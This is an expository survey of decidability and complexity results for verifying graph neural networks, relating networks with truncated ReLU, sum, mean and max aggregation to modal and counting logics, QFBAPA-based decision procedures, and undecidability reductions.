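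$$\varphi_{\ell,j} := \sum_k \big( c_{jk} \times 1_{\varphi_{\ell-1,k}} + a_{jk} \times \#\varphi_{\ell-1,k} \big) + b_j \geq 1$$

where the c's are the entries of that layer's $W_{\text{own}}$, the a's are those of $W_{\text{out}}$, and the b's are its constants. The formula is correct because all node values stay 0 or 1. If the inputs to a layer are whole numbers and the weights are integers, the sum is a whole number, and truncated ReLU turns it into 1 if it is at least 1 and into 0 otherwise. A truth value is then enough to record each entry.

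The formula's length depends on whether we write out repeated subformulas each time or store them once. Suppose a network has five layers with ten entries each and no zero weights. Each formula refers to all ten formulas of the layer below, once through $1_\varphi$ and once through #φ. Written out in full, a formula for the last layer would mention labels 20^5 = 3.2 million times. But the whole network has only 50 different formulas with 20 references each, so if we store each formula once and point to it wherever it recurs, we need only 1,000 references. The translation takes polynomial time with this sharing, but without it the length grows exponentially with the number of layers.

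Some satisfiability procedures need the formula written out in full. For these, Nunn and colleagues give each shared subformula a new label and add the condition that, at every node within reach of the chosen node, the label is true exactly when the subformula is. The resulting formula is only polynomially longer than the shared version. It is satisfiable exactly when the original is, which is enough for the checks, though it is not strictly equivalent because it uses labels that the original graphs lack.

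### From formulas back to networks

The reverse translation gives each subformula its own entry in the node vectors, which becomes 1 where the subformula is true and 0 where it is false. If x and y are the entries for φ and ψ, truncated ReLU computes the connectives as follows:

| Formula | Input to truncated ReLU |
|---|---|
| ¬φ | 1 − x |
| φ ∧ ψ | x + y − 1 |
| φ ∨ ψ | x + y |
| ξ ≥ c | ξ − c + 1 |

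For example, Nunn and colleagues translate 3 × #q ≥ 8 into truncated ReLU(3 × #q − 7). Two neighbours with label q give −1, which becomes 0, and three give 2, which becomes 1. The early layers compute the simple subformulas and later layers compute those that depend on them, so the network has about as many layers as the formula has subformulas. This translation also takes polynomial time.

K# formulas can be translated into this type of network and back, so the two can express exactly the same properties. A specification can itself be turned into a network, and any proof that satisfiability is hard for K# also applies to the networks.

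### Networks with fractional weights

Training rarely produces integer weights. With fractions, a node value can lie strictly between 0 and 1, and a single truth value no longer records it. Suppose the first layer computes y(v) = truncated ReLU(½ × #blue). Then y is 0, ½ or 1, and each value has its own formula: #blue = 0, #blue = 1 and #blue ≥ 2. If a second layer accepts v when the y values of its neighbours add up to at least 2, we can count the neighbours with each value separately:

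$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \#(\#\text{blue} = 1) + \#(\#\text{blue} \geq 2) \geq 2$$

Multiplying by 2 gives integer coefficients and so a formula of K#.

Benedikt and colleagues prove that this method always works if the weights are rational and the activation function is eventually constant, meaning that it is constant below some threshold and constant above another. Truncated ReLU is one example. The key step is showing that each layer can produce only finitely many different vectors, even though there are infinitely many graphs.

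The proof is by induction on the layers. The labels are 0 or 1, so there are finitely many possible initial vectors. Suppose that all values at one layer are multiples of 1/p, and that all weights and constants in the next layer are multiples of 1/q. Every product of a weight and a value is then a multiple of 1/(pq), and so is any sum of these products and the constants, however many neighbours a node has. The sum can be arbitrarily large, but truncated ReLU maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and there are only pq + 1 multiples of 1/(pq) in that range. The next layer therefore also has finitely many possible values, and we can list them from the weights alone. The list may include values that no graph produces, but the formula is still correct, only longer.

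Once the list of possible vectors is complete, each vector gets a formula that is true at exactly the nodes with that vector. The network's formula is the disjunction of the formulas for the vectors it accepts.

The induction also works for bidirectional networks and for networks with a global readout, though K# itself counts only outgoing neighbours. Benedikt and colleagues use a logic called MP², whose counting formulas have the form

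$$\sum_t \lambda_t \cdot \#_y\big[\varepsilon_t(x,y) \wedge \varphi_t(y)\big] \geq \delta$$

Here the λ's and δ are integers, and $\#_y[\ldots]$ is the number of nodes y that meet the condition in brackets. The guard $\varepsilon_t$ determines which nodes can be counted: E(x, y) allows those that x points to, E(y, x) allows those that point to x, and ⊤ allows all nodes. Such an inequality is called a Presburger quantifier, after Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication.

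The three guards correspond to the matrices $W_{\text{out}}$, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{all}}$. If a matrix is zero in every layer, the formula does not need the matching guard. Benedikt and colleagues also translate MP² back into truncated ReLU networks in polynomial time. We can therefore turn any network with an eventually constant activation function into a formula, and that formula into a truncated ReLU network, so no other eventually constant activation function can express more than truncated ReLU. Having a formula does not guarantee an algorithm, because satisfiability is undecidable for both the networks and MP² when both a readout and bidirectional edges are allowed.

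MP² has no counterpart of $1_\varphi$, so its formula for the example network needs separate cases for red and non-red nodes. According to Schwarzentruber, MP² and K# have the same expressive power, presumably on the networks K# covers, but K# can probably express some properties more briefly.

### Where the finiteness argument fails

The induction needs a common denominator, which irrational weights don't have. Benedikt and colleagues describe a one-layer bidirectional network that computes truncated ReLU(√2 × m − n), where m is the number of labelled nodes that v points to and n is the number that point to v. The value is about 0.414 for m = 1 and n = 1, 0.243 for m = 3 and n = 4, and 0.071 for m = 5 and n = 7. For every m, we can choose n so that the value lies between 0 and 1, and no two of these values are equal, because otherwise √2 would be a ratio of whole numbers. One layer can therefore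 produce infinitely many values, so no finite list of formulas covers them.

This matters little for trained networks, whose stored weights are all rational. Plain ReLU is a bigger practical obstacle. It has no upper limit, so it can output infinitely many values even with integer weights. Schwarzentruber writes that no clear match between ReLU networks and a modal logic is known yet. Algorithms for these networks use a different kind of arithmetic formula.

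One can also avoid the problem by allowing the activation function itself as a symbol in the formula, as Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard do for quantized networks. The translation is then immediate because the formula repeats the network's calculation, but all the difficulty moves to the satisfiability procedure.

### The cost of listing values

The list of possible values can be finite but still far too long to write down. Benedikt and colleagues give the example of a layer that computes truncated ReLU(1/k × #blue). Its output can take k + 1 values (0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1), but writing the weight 1/k takes only about as many symbols as k has digits. If k has 20 digits, the list has at least 10^19 entries. The number of values is therefore exponential in the size of the network's description.

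Depth makes this worse because the denominators multiply. If all weights have one decimal place, an entry can take up to 1,001 values after three layers. A vector with 16 such entries has about 10^48 candidates, and the MP² translation needs a formula for each. Schwarzentruber extends the K# translation more compactly, by listing the values of each entry separately. This is enough because a layer only adds up weighted entries. If M is a common denominator of the weights, an entry at layer t is a multiple of 1/M^t, and its sum over the neighbours is a weighted count with a term for each multiple. Schwarzentruber says there is no blow-up if M is written in unary. That seems right only for a fixed number of layers, since there are M^t terms, which is more than a million for M = 2 and t = 20.

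The general method can list far more candidates than the values that actually occur. For example, the weight 0.1 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number equal to 13,421,773 divided by 2^27. For a layer that computes truncated ReLU(0.1 × #blue) exactly with this stored weight, the method lists more than 134 million candidates. Only eleven can occur, one each for zero to nine blue neighbours and one for ten or more.

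Sharing subformulas does not help here because different values have different formulas. Schwarzentruber lists as an open problem whether truncated ReLU networks have a convenient logic that avoids the exponential growth. However, an algorithm can avoid writing down the whole formula. Benedikt and colleagues show that each value of a truncated ReLU network fits in polynomially many bits, so an algorithm can guess the values it needs one at a time.

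### Logics for maximum and mean

All the translations so far are for networks that add up the vectors of a node's neighbours. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (Schönherr and Lutz, 2025) compares sums with maxima and means for local, outgoing-only networks on directed graphs with 0/1 labels. The table gives the matching logic in two settings. In the first, one formula must be correct on graphs of every size, as verification on all graphs requires. In the second, the network and the formula may differ for each number of nodes.

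| Aggregation | One formula for all sizes | A formula for each size |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | modal logic | modal logic |
| Sum | graded modal logic, for first-order properties only | graded modal logic |
| Mean | modal logic, for first-order properties only | ratio modal logic |
| Mean, continuous functions | alternation-free modal logic, for first-order properties only | ratio modal logic |

Networks that aggregate by maximum are the simplest case. A maximum does not depend on how often a value occurs, which matches modal logic, since modal logic can express "some neighbour satisfies φ" and "every neighbour satisfies φ" but cannot count. The maximum of values from a finite set is also in that set, so every layer has finitely many possible vectors, whatever the weights and the activation function. Every such network, even one with plain ReLU or a weight of √2, therefore has an equivalent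 modal formula.

A mean depends only on proportions, so a mean network gives the same answers if we replace every node of a graph by c copies and every edge by edges between all the corresponding copies. It therefore cannot compute "at least two blue neighbours". Ratio modal logic, which can express that at least a given fraction of the neighbours satisfy φ, seems the natural match, and the match is exact for graphs of a fixed size.

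For graphs of unlimited size, the match fails if the functions that combine vectors are continuous, as ReLU, truncated ReLU and sigmoid are. One blue neighbour among a million changes the mean by only a millionth. The network can detect "some neighbour is blue" by testing whether the mean is above 0, and "every neighbour is blue" by testing whether the mean for non-blue neighbours is exactly 0. But a continuous network has only one threshold, at the very end, which can't perform both kinds of test. Alternation-free modal logic lets a formula nest "some neighbour" or nest "every neighbour", but not mix them. So no continuous mean network computes "some neighbour has only blue neighbours", although a maximum network can.

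Schönherr and Lutz leave open which logic exactly matches mean networks outside first-order logic. They show that a continuous mean network can check whether v has more red neighbours than blue ones, which ratio modal logic cannot express. However, no such network can check whether more than half of v's neighbours have mostly blue neighbours, which ratio modal logic can express. The open question matters for verification because mean is often the default in software such as PyTorch Geometric, and Pinterest's recommender system PinSAGE uses it. Listing the possible values does not work for means either, since the mean of a single 0/1 label over v's neighbours can be any fraction between 0 and 1.

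Designers can also choose an architecture that keeps the network within a known logic. *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025) matches several types of network with modal logics and other fragments of first-order logic. These networks use bounded aggregation, which ignores repetitions of a vector beyond some fixed number. With a bound of 10, the network cannot distinguish 500 identical neighbours from 10. It therefore cannot compare large counts or check in general whether a node has more red neighbours than blue ones.

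## How can an algorithm cover infinitely many graphs?

A search that tests graphs one by one never finishes when the claim is true. An algorithm can avoid this for local networks with truncated ReLU, exact rational arithmetic and 0/1 labels. The network's answer at a node depends only on a tree of limited depth, and each node in that tree needs only a few kinds of neighbour. The algorithm can therefore work through the finitely many combinations of kinds.

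### Unfolding a graph into a tree

A layer combines a node's vector with those of its neighbours, so a node's vector after L layers depends only on nodes within L edges of it. That part of the graph can still contain cycles and shared neighbours, but a local network can't detect either. When a node adds up its neighbours' vectors, it makes no difference whether other nodes also have edges to those neighbours, so we can give every node its own copy of each neighbour without changing any sum.

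Doing this to depth L gives the previous section's tree of paths from v, called the unfolding of the graph. Each tree node has the labels of the node where its path ends. In the first section's first graph, a points to b and c, and c points to b. Its unfolding from a has root a, children b and c, and a second copy of b below c. A cycle unfolds into a long branch, so a single blue node with an edge to itself becomes a chain of L + 1 blue nodes.

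Benedikt and colleagues prove that the root of this tree gets the same vector as v. They show by induction that after ℓ layers, every tree node at depth L − ℓ or less has the same vector as the node it copies. The nodes at depth L have lost their neighbours, so their vectors can be wrong from the first layer on. This error moves up only one level per layer, so after L layers it has reached at most the root's children.

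For bidirectional networks, the paths can also follow edges backwards, but they can't immediately return along the edge they just used. Otherwise a node would count its parent twice, once as the parent and once as a copy below.

So if a local network accepts some node of some graph, it also accepts the root of a tree with depth at most L. This tree-model property holds for every activation function, including plain ReLU, but not for networks with a global readout, because unfolding changes the total number of nodes. It also holds for formulas of K#, the counting logic from the previous section, with the nesting depth of # in place of L. A test formula such as φ ∧ ¬A is therefore satisfiable only if some tree within that depth satisfies it.

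### Sorting neighbours into kinds

There are still infinitely many trees of a given depth, because a node can have any number of children. A K# formula restricts the children through inequalities on counts #ψ₁, ..., #ψ_d. Checking that these inequalities have a solution in whole numbers and that each ψ with a positive count is satisfiable is not enough, because the counts are related. For example, no node can have #red = 3, #¬red = 0, #blue = 1 and #¬blue = 1, because the first two counts add up to three children and the last two to only two. Schwarzentruber acknowledges that the 2023 version of the procedure, published with Nunn, mistakenly left out the reasoning needed to catch such conflicts.

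The remedy is to sort neighbours into kinds according to which of the ψ's are true of them. With two formulas, red and blue, there are four kinds: 11 (both), 10 (only red), 01 (only blue) and 00 (neither). If s₁₁, s₁₀, s₀₁ and s₀₀ are the numbers of neighbours of each kind, then #red = s₁₀ + s₁₁ and #¬red = s₀₀ + s₀₁, so the counts now add up correctly. We then need to find whole numbers for the four sizes that satisfy the inequalities.

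This is a special case of satisfiability in QFBAPA, short for quantifier-free Boolean algebra with Presburger arithmetic. QFBAPA formulas combine statements about sets with linear arithmetic on the sets' sizes. Schwarzentruber gives this example:

$$|\text{pianist} \cap \text{student}| + x \geq 5 \;\wedge\; (|\text{pianist}| \leq 10 \,\vee\, |\text{student}| \leq 10)$$

Such a formula is satisfiable if some finite sets and integers make it true. Here, each set consists of the neighbours where a particular ψ is true.

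### Why QFBAPA is in NP

The obvious proof that a formula is satisfiable lists the members of each set. That list can be too long for NP, because a formula can use a 21-digit number to require a set of 10^20 elements. The proof could instead group elements that belong to exactly the same sets and give only the size of each group, but this list can also be too long, because 50 sets produce 2^50 possible groups, or about 10^15.

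Most kinds can be empty. Eisenbrand and Shmonin proved in 2006 that if a formula about the sizes of d sets has a solution, it has one with at most 2d log₂(4d) non-empty kinds. The bound is 106 of the 1,024 possible kinds for d = 10, and 252 of more than a million for d = 20.

The proof works by exchanging neighbours. Suppose a node has 3 neighbours that are only red, 5 that are only blue, 2 that are both and 1 that is neither. An only-red and an only-blue neighbour together contribute one red label and one blue label, as do a neighbour with both labels and a neighbour with neither. We can therefore replace the first pair with the second three times, which leaves 0 only-red, 2 only-blue, 5 both and 4 neither. The node still has 11 neighbours, of which 5 are red and 7 are blue, but they are now of three kinds instead of four.

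Such an exchange always exists when there are too many kinds. Write each non-empty kind as a vector of d zeros and ones. With n non-empty kinds, we can form 2^n groups of kinds. Each entry of a group's vector sum is between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)^d different sums. If n is above the bound, 2^n is larger than (n + 1)^d, so two different groups have the same sum. We set aside any kinds the two groups share, then repeatedly remove one neighbour of each kind in one group and add one neighbour of each kind in the other, until some kind is empty. All the counts stay the same, and no new kind appears.

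The sizes also have short descriptions. If a system of linear inequalities has a whole-number solution, it has one whose numbers have polynomially many digits. So a proof of satisfiability can list the non-empty kinds and their sizes, and checking it takes only additions and comparisons. QFBAPA satisfiability is therefore in NP. Chernobrovkin and colleagues show that it is also in NP when the arithmetic uses fixed-width numbers, if the number of bits is given in unary.

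### The procedure

Schwarzentruber uses these ideas in a procedure for K#. The procedure takes as input a set of formulas that must all be true at the same node.

1. Choose which of the node's labels are true. For each expression 1_φ, choose whether φ is true, replace the expression by 1 or 0, and add φ or ¬φ to the set. For each "or", choose a side that must be true. If the set now contains a formula and its negation, this choice fails.
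2. What remains are inequalities on some counts #ψ₁, ..., #ψ_d. Choose at most 2d log₂(4d) kinds of neighbour.
3. Replace each #ψᵢ by the total size of the chosen kinds for which ψᵢ is true, and require each of these kinds to have at least one neighbour. If the inequalities have no solution in whole numbers, the choice fails.
4. For each chosen kind, run the whole procedure on the formulas that describe it, which are ψᵢ if ψᵢ is true for that kind and ¬ψᵢ if it is false. If any of these runs fails, the choice fails.

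The formulas are satisfiable exactly when some series of choices never fails. If a series succeeds, we can build a graph that satisfies the formulas by taking the graph that step 4 gives for each kind of neighbour and attaching as many copies of it to the node as step 3 requires. Conversely, if a graph satisfies the formulas, the procedure can copy its choices from that graph. The graph may have too many kinds of neighbour, but the exchange argument reduces their number without introducing new kinds, which might be impossible. For example, no neighbour satisfies #blue ≥ 2 but not #blue ≥ 1.

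There are only finitely many series of choices. If all of them fail, no graph of any size satisfies the formulas.

The procedure checks one kind of neighbour at a time and erases that work before moving on to the next. Identical neighbours need only one check, however many there are. At any moment, the procedure stores only the kinds and sizes for the nodes on one branch of the tree. The branch is no longer than the formula's nesting depth, so polynomial memory is enough.

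The running time can be far larger than the memory use suggests. For a network with integer weights, ten labels and five layers of ten entries each, describing the root involves up to 50 counts, ten for the labels and ten for each of the first four layers. Describing its children involves up to 40, and so on down to 10. The bound allows up to 764 kinds at the root and 106 at the lowest level with counts. Listing the kinds along one branch takes about 10 kilobytes, plus the space for their sizes, but a single series of choices may require about 5 trillion calls, and the procedure may have to try many series. These figures are upper limits, and a particular network may need far fewer kinds and calls.

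### Two runs on the example network

The formula for the example network is ψ := #blue − 2 × 1_red ≥ 1. The second layer from the previous section accepts a node if ψ is true at two or more of its neighbours, so the formula for the two-layer network is #ψ ≥ 2.

Suppose we want to prove that every node this network accepts has at least two neighbours that each have a blue neighbour. With χ := #blue ≥ 1, the test formula is

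$$(\#\psi \geq 2) \wedge (\#\chi \leq 1)$$

Let the first digit of a kind stand for ψ and the second for χ. Step 3 then requires

$$s_{11} + s_{10} \geq 2, \qquad s_{11} + s_{01} \leq 1$$

These inequalities have solutions, such as s₁₁ = s₁₀ = 1 with the other sizes 0. But s₁₁ is at most 1, so every solution has at least one neighbour of kind 10, for which ψ is true and χ is false. Step 4 must therefore run the procedure on ψ and ¬χ. The neighbour must satisfy #blue ≥ 3 and #blue ≤ 0 if it is red, or #blue ≥ 1 and #blue ≤ 0 if it is not. Both choices fail, so every series of choices for the test formula fails, and the claim is true on every directed graph.

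Now take the claim that the two-layer network accepts every node with at least two neighbours that each have at least two blue neighbours. With θ := #blue ≥ 2, the test formula is

$$(\#\theta \geq 2) \wedge (\#\psi \leq 1)$$

The procedure can choose a single kind, with θ true and ψ false, and give it size 2. It then runs on θ and ¬ψ. If the neighbour is not red, the neighbour needs #blue ≥ 2 and #blue ≤ 0, which is impossible. If the neighbour is red, it needs #blue ≥ 2 and #blue ≤ 2, so two blue neighbours are enough. The last call searches for a node with the label blue and nothing else, and succeeds.

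Together, the pieces form a seven-node tree in which an unlabelled root has edges to two red nodes, and each red node has edges to two blue nodes of its own. Running the network confirms the counterexample. The first layer computes 2 − 2 = 0 at both red nodes, so the second layer rejects the root.

A tree is not always the smallest counterexample. The same claim also fails on a graph with two nodes, each both red and blue, with an edge to itself and to the other. Each node has two blue neighbours, and so does each of its neighbours, but the first layer computes 0 at both nodes. Unfolding this graph to depth 2 gives a seven-node tree with the same shape as the one above.

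### Fractional weights and edges in both directions

With fractional weights, the K# translation can be exponentially long because it lists every value an entry can take. Schwarzentruber avoids this by treating the value as part of a neighbour's kind. An entry has only one value at a time, so it can be written in binary. The previous section's layer with the stored weight 0.1 has more than 134 million possible values, but recording one adds only 28 bits to the description of a kind.

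Benedikt and colleagues apply the procedure directly to the network, without a formula. They describe a node by its history, which lists its vector at the start and after each layer. The algorithm guesses a history for the root that ends in acceptance, then the histories of its children and how many children have each one. The guesses must satisfy one linear constraint per vector entry and layer. The weighted sum for an entry must equal the entry's value if that value is strictly between 0 and 1, be at most 0 if the value is 0, and be at least 1 if the value is 1. The number of constraints is the total number of entries in all layers, so a polynomial number of different histories is again enough.

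This version also handles bidirectional networks, where a child's vector can depend on its parent's. To account for this, the algorithm passes the parent's history with each call.

### How hard the problem is

Benedikt and colleagues prove that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for local truncated-ReLU networks with rational weights and 0/1 labels. This holds for outgoing-only and bidirectional networks on directed graphs, and for undirected graphs. Validity is also PSPACE-complete, because PSPACE is closed under complement.

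The lower bound comes from the problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. For example, ∃p₁ ∀p₂ (p₁ ∨ p₂) means that some value of p₁ makes "p₁ or p₂" true whatever the value of p₂. This formula is true because p₁ can be true. Replacing "p₁ or p₂" with "p₁ equals p₂" would make it false.

Schwarzentruber translates these formulas into modal logic, using the earlier formula that forces a tree to contain every combination of labels, with one new label per level. For ∃p₁ ∀p₂ (p₁ ∨ p₂), the translation adds the requirement that some neighbour of the root has only neighbours where p₁ ∨ p₂ is true. The root's neighbour corresponds to a value of p₁, and its own neighbours cover both values of p₂. The modal formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when the quantified formula is true. Since modal formulas translate into networks of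 polynomial size, a fast algorithm for the networks would also give a fast algorithm for quantified Boolean formulas.

These networks get deeper as the number of variables grows. If the number of layers is fixed, the procedure makes only polynomially many calls per series of choices, and Benedikt and colleagues show that satisfiability is NP-complete. Two layers already make it NP-hard, even on a graph with a single node. The node's labels are the variables of a formula made of clauses. The first layer evaluates each clause, and the second accepts if all are true.

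Counterexamples can be exponentially large because of depth, as in the tree with every combination of labels, or because weights and constants can be large numbers. For instance, a one-layer network that computes truncated ReLU(#blue − 10^20 + 1) accepts only nodes with at least 10^20 blue neighbours. The network's description is short, and the procedure only has to write down the size 10^20, but nobody could store the graph. Benedikt and colleagues also show that if a network of this type accepts any node, it accepts the root of a tree whose size is at most exponential in the length of the network's description.

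Benedikt and colleagues also show that satisfiability is decidable for local networks with any computable activation function that is eventually constant, but they give no complexity bound. They translate the networks into a logic that Bednarczyk and colleagues proved decidable in 2021. The same method decides universal satisfiability, the question of whether a network accepts every node of some graph. Checking finite trees isn't always enough to settle that question, as the example network showed, but the 2021 logic is not restricted to trees.

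### Monotonic networks and Datalog rules

Some networks with plain ReLU also have a simple logical description. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) studies local, outgoing-only networks with 0/1 labels, on graphs that can have several types of edges. The weights are never negative, although the constants can be. Each layer takes a sum or a maximum over the neighbours. The activation function must never decrease or be negative, and it must have no upper limit. ReLU meets these conditions, but truncated ReLU and sigmoid do not, because they have upper limits.

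In these networks, adding a label or an edge can raise values but never lower them, so it can't turn "accept" into "reject". The example network is not monotonic, because its weight for red is −2.

Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that every such network is equivalent to a finite set of rules in Datalog, a rule language for databases. Suppose a one-layer network computes ReLU(½ × #blue + red − 1), where red is 0 or 1, and accepts if the result is at least 1. It then accepts a red node with two blue neighbours, or any node with four. The rule for red nodes is

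$$\text{red}(x) \wedge E(x,y_1) \wedge E(x,y_2) \wedge \text{blue}(y_1) \wedge \text{blue}(y_2) \wedge y_1 \neq y_2 \;\rightarrow\; \text{accept}(x)$$

A second rule, without red(x), requires four different blue neighbours. Datalog systems normally apply rules repeatedly until they produce no new facts, but here we apply them only once.

It may seem surprising that a few rules are enough, since a rule mentions a fixed number of nodes while a sum can include any number of neighbours. The reason is that once a monotonic network has enough evidence to accept, more neighbours can't change the answer. Let β be the total a layer needs before activation, b its lowest constant, w its smallest non-zero weight and ε the smallest non-zero value a neighbour's entry can have. Then

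$$C = \left\lceil \frac{\beta - b}{w \cdot \varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

neighbours with non-zero values are always enough. In the example, β = 1, b = −1, w = ½ and ε = 1, so C = 4. Tena Cucala and colleagues call this number the layer's capacity and compute it backwards from the last layer. They show that replacing each sum by the sum of the C largest values never changes the network's answers.

This works only if there is a smallest non-zero value ε. With non-negative weights there always is one, because only finitely many possible values lie below any given limit. With negative weights there may not be. For example, the values √2 × m − n from the previous section can get as close to 0 as we like.

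Monotonicity makes some claims about all graphs easy to check. To prove that the network accepts every node with at least four blue neighbours, we can run it on a single graph, in which an unlabelled node has edges to four blue nodes and there are no other labels or edges. If the network accepts the unlabelled node, the claim holds, because every other graph where a node has at least four blue neighbours only adds labels, nodes or edges to this one.

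If the network uses only maxima, the rules do not need conditions such as y₁ ≠ y₂, because a maximum does not depend on how many neighbours share a value. Tena Cucala and colleagues cite earlier results in which monotonic networks of this kind performed about as well as other recent methods at filling in missing facts in knowledge graphs. For such tasks, a developer may be able to get a network with exact rules without losing much accuracy.

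### Implementations

Much of this work remains theoretical. Tena Cucala and colleagues show that an algorithm can compute the Datalog rules for any monotonic max-sum network, but they leave a practical method to future work. Nunn and colleagues also leave a verification tool based on K# to future work, and Schwarzentruber's notes from August 2026 list an efficient implementation as an open question.

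PSPACE-completeness alone doesn't rule out a useful tool. Nunn and colleagues point out that many practical problems are in PSPACE, including checking a system against a specification in linear temporal logic, which describes how the system may behave over time. They suggest guiding the search with heuristics, but say this needs thorough investigation.

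## For which networks can no algorithm decide the question?

The procedure in the previous section works for local networks with truncated ReLU because a node can have only finitely many values and the answer at a node depends only on a tree of limited depth. Networks with plain ReLU lack the first property, and networks with a global readout lack the second. For many classes of such networks, though not all, no algorithm can decide whether a given network accepts some node of some graph.

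To prove this, researchers use a reduction, in which they take a problem that no algorithm can solve and translate every instance of it into a network. The network accepts some graph exactly when the instance has a solution, so an algorithm that could decide whether such a network accepts any graph would also solve the original problem.

### A puzzle with tiles

Sälzer and Lange start from Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that Emil Post described in 1946. Each tile has an upper word and a lower word, and we can use any tile as often as we like. The question is whether some row of tiles has the same text along the top as along the bottom. They give this example:

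| Tile | Upper word | Lower word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
| 3 | ba | bb |

The row 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution, because the upper words aab, ba, aab, b and the lower words aa, bb, aa, abb both join to form aabbaaabb.

Other sets of tiles have no solution, or only very long ones. No algorithm can decide for every set whether a solution exists, even if the words use only two letters.

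### A solution as a graph

The reduction turns a row of tiles into an undirected graph made of three chains of nodes. One chain spells the upper text, with a node for each letter, and another spells the lower text. Each of these two chains has an extra node to mark its end. Edges join each node of the upper chain to the node at the same position in the lower chain.

The third chain has a node for each tile in the row. Each node has an edge to the letter where the tile's upper word starts and another to the letter where its lower word starts. In the example, the upper words start at letters 1, 4, 6 and 9, and the lower words at letters 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the second tile's node has edges to the fourth upper letter and the third lower letter. The whole graph has 24 nodes, ten in each text chain and four for the tiles.

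Most graphs do not have this form, so the network needs conditions that only correct encodings meet. All the conditions are linear. At each node, they compare weighted sums of the node's labels and its neighbours' labels with constants, and they can contain "and" and "or". Across the whole graph, they compare the labels' totals.

Labels can be any real numbers, so each node can be numbered by its position in its chain. The first node has the number 1 and the second has 2. For every node between the first and the last, twice its number must equal the sum of the numbers on either side, which forces the sequence 3, 4, 5 and so on. These conditions still allow a separate ring of nodes that all have the number 7, since 2 × 7 = 7 + 7. The totals exclude such rings, because the number of nodes in a chain must equal the number on its last node, and a ring adds nodes without changing that number.

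The remaining conditions check the text:

- The nodes of each chain carry the marks L, M and R in rotation, which distinguishes a node's next neighbour from its previous one.
- Each text node also stores copies of the letters that follow it, up to the length of the longest word. Where the upper word aab starts, the conditions can then require the letters a, a and b, with another tile or the end of the chain right after them.
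- The two nodes on a rung must have the same letter.
- Each node of the third chain must have edges to an upper and a lower word from the same tile, and these edges must follow the order of the tiles.

A graph that meets all the conditions spells out a solution, and every solution gives such a graph.

### From conditions to a network

For each condition, the network computes an error that is 0 if the condition holds and positive if it fails. The error for x ≤ m is

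$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x-m) - \text{ReLU}(x-m-1)\big)$$

This is 0 for every x up to m, rises to 1 at m + 1 and then stays at 1.

To combine two conditions with "and", the network adds their errors. No error is negative, so the sum is 0 only if both errors are. Combining conditions with "or" is harder. If f and g are the two errors and g is never more than k, the network computes

$$\text{ReLU}\big(g - k \times \text{ReLU}(1-f)\big)$$

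The result is 0 if f is 0, and g if f is at least 1. But if f = 0.5 and g = 0.4k, the result is 0 even though both conditions fail. The method therefore works only if f can't lie strictly between 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange ensure this by writing the conditions so that one side of every "or" involves only labels that should be whole numbers. Another error term is positive whenever such a label has a disallowed value.

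The readout adds up the errors of all nodes and checks the totals. Its output is 0 exactly when the graph encodes a solution, so no algorithm can decide for every such graph classifier whether some graph gives the output 0. If the network has a second output that is always 0, the question becomes whether the two outputs can tie, which is the undecidable question from the second section.

Limiting the number of layers does not make the problem decidable, because the network adds up neighbours' labels only once before the readout. But the same limit reduces the complexity to NP for local truncated-ReLU networks. Limiting every node to four neighbours does not make the problem decidable either, because no node in the three chains has more than four.

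A local node classifier can't collect errors from the whole graph. However, Sälzer and Lange point out that the proof still works for node classifiers if the specification can require one node to have edges to all the others, because that node can then collect the errors. Chernobrovkin and colleagues note that a network without a readout can do the same calculation as one with a readout if the graph has a second type of edge that joins every pair of nodes. A readout therefore hardly affects how much computation a network needs to run, but it makes verification harder because the search must be limited to graphs where the second type of edge joins every pair.

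### Multiplying with edges

The position numbers in this proof can be arbitrarily large. Benedikt and colleagues prove undecidability with labels that are only 0 or 1, starting from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

We can break any such equation into steps of the form x = 1, x = y + z or x = y × z. For example, x² = 2y² + 1 becomes p = x × x, q = y × y, r = q + q, u = 1 and p = r + u. The graph represents each variable's value as the number of nodes with a particular label. A readout can compare these counts directly, so addition is easy to check. Multiplication is harder to check because a layer can multiply only by its own fixed weights.

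Benedikt and colleagues therefore express multiplication through edges. To check x = y × z, their formula imposes two conditions:

- Every Y-node has edges to as many X-nodes as there are Z-nodes in the graph.
- Every X-node has exactly one incoming edge from a Y-node.

Suppose there are three Y-nodes and two Z-nodes. Each Y-node then has edges to two X-nodes, and no two Y-nodes share an X-node, so there are six X-nodes. Each step of the equation has its own set of nodes, so the edges for different steps do not interfere. Further conditions require each variable to have the same number of nodes in every set.

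The first condition compares a node's neighbours with a total for the whole graph, so it needs a readout. The second concerns incoming edges, so it needs a bidirectional network. Both conditions have yes/no answers, which truncated ReLU can pass on. Satisfiability is therefore undecidable for bidirectional truncated-ReLU networks with a readout. It is also undecidable on undirected graphs, where every edge runs both ways.

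Therefore, no algorithm can take such a network and compute an upper limit on the size of the smallest graph it accepts. If one could, we could decide the question by testing every graph up to that size. Local truncated-ReLU networks do have such a limit, as the previous section showed.

### What plain ReLU adds

With plain ReLU, a node can pass on its count of neighbours, and other nodes can add up these counts. A local ReLU network can then check, for example, whether a node v has as many two-step paths to green nodes as to blue ones, because it can subtract one count from the other, however large they are. Local truncated-ReLU networks cannot check this. Suppose v has two neighbours, one with edges to n green nodes and the other with edges to n blue nodes. Benedikt and colleagues show that for any local truncated-ReLU network, there is an n beyond which adding one more blue node does not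 change the network's answer at v.

Passing on counts also makes multiplication easier. If each of three Y-nodes has two marked neighbours, and no other nodes have any, a readout can add the counts 2 + 2 + 2 and compare the total with the number of X-nodes. The network still has to check that each Y-node has as many marked neighbours as there are Z-nodes, but it no longer needs a condition on incoming edges. Two Y-nodes may share a marked neighbour, because the total is the number of edges, not nodes. This explains why the question is undecidable even for outgoing-only ReLU networks with a readout, as Benedikt and colleagues prove.

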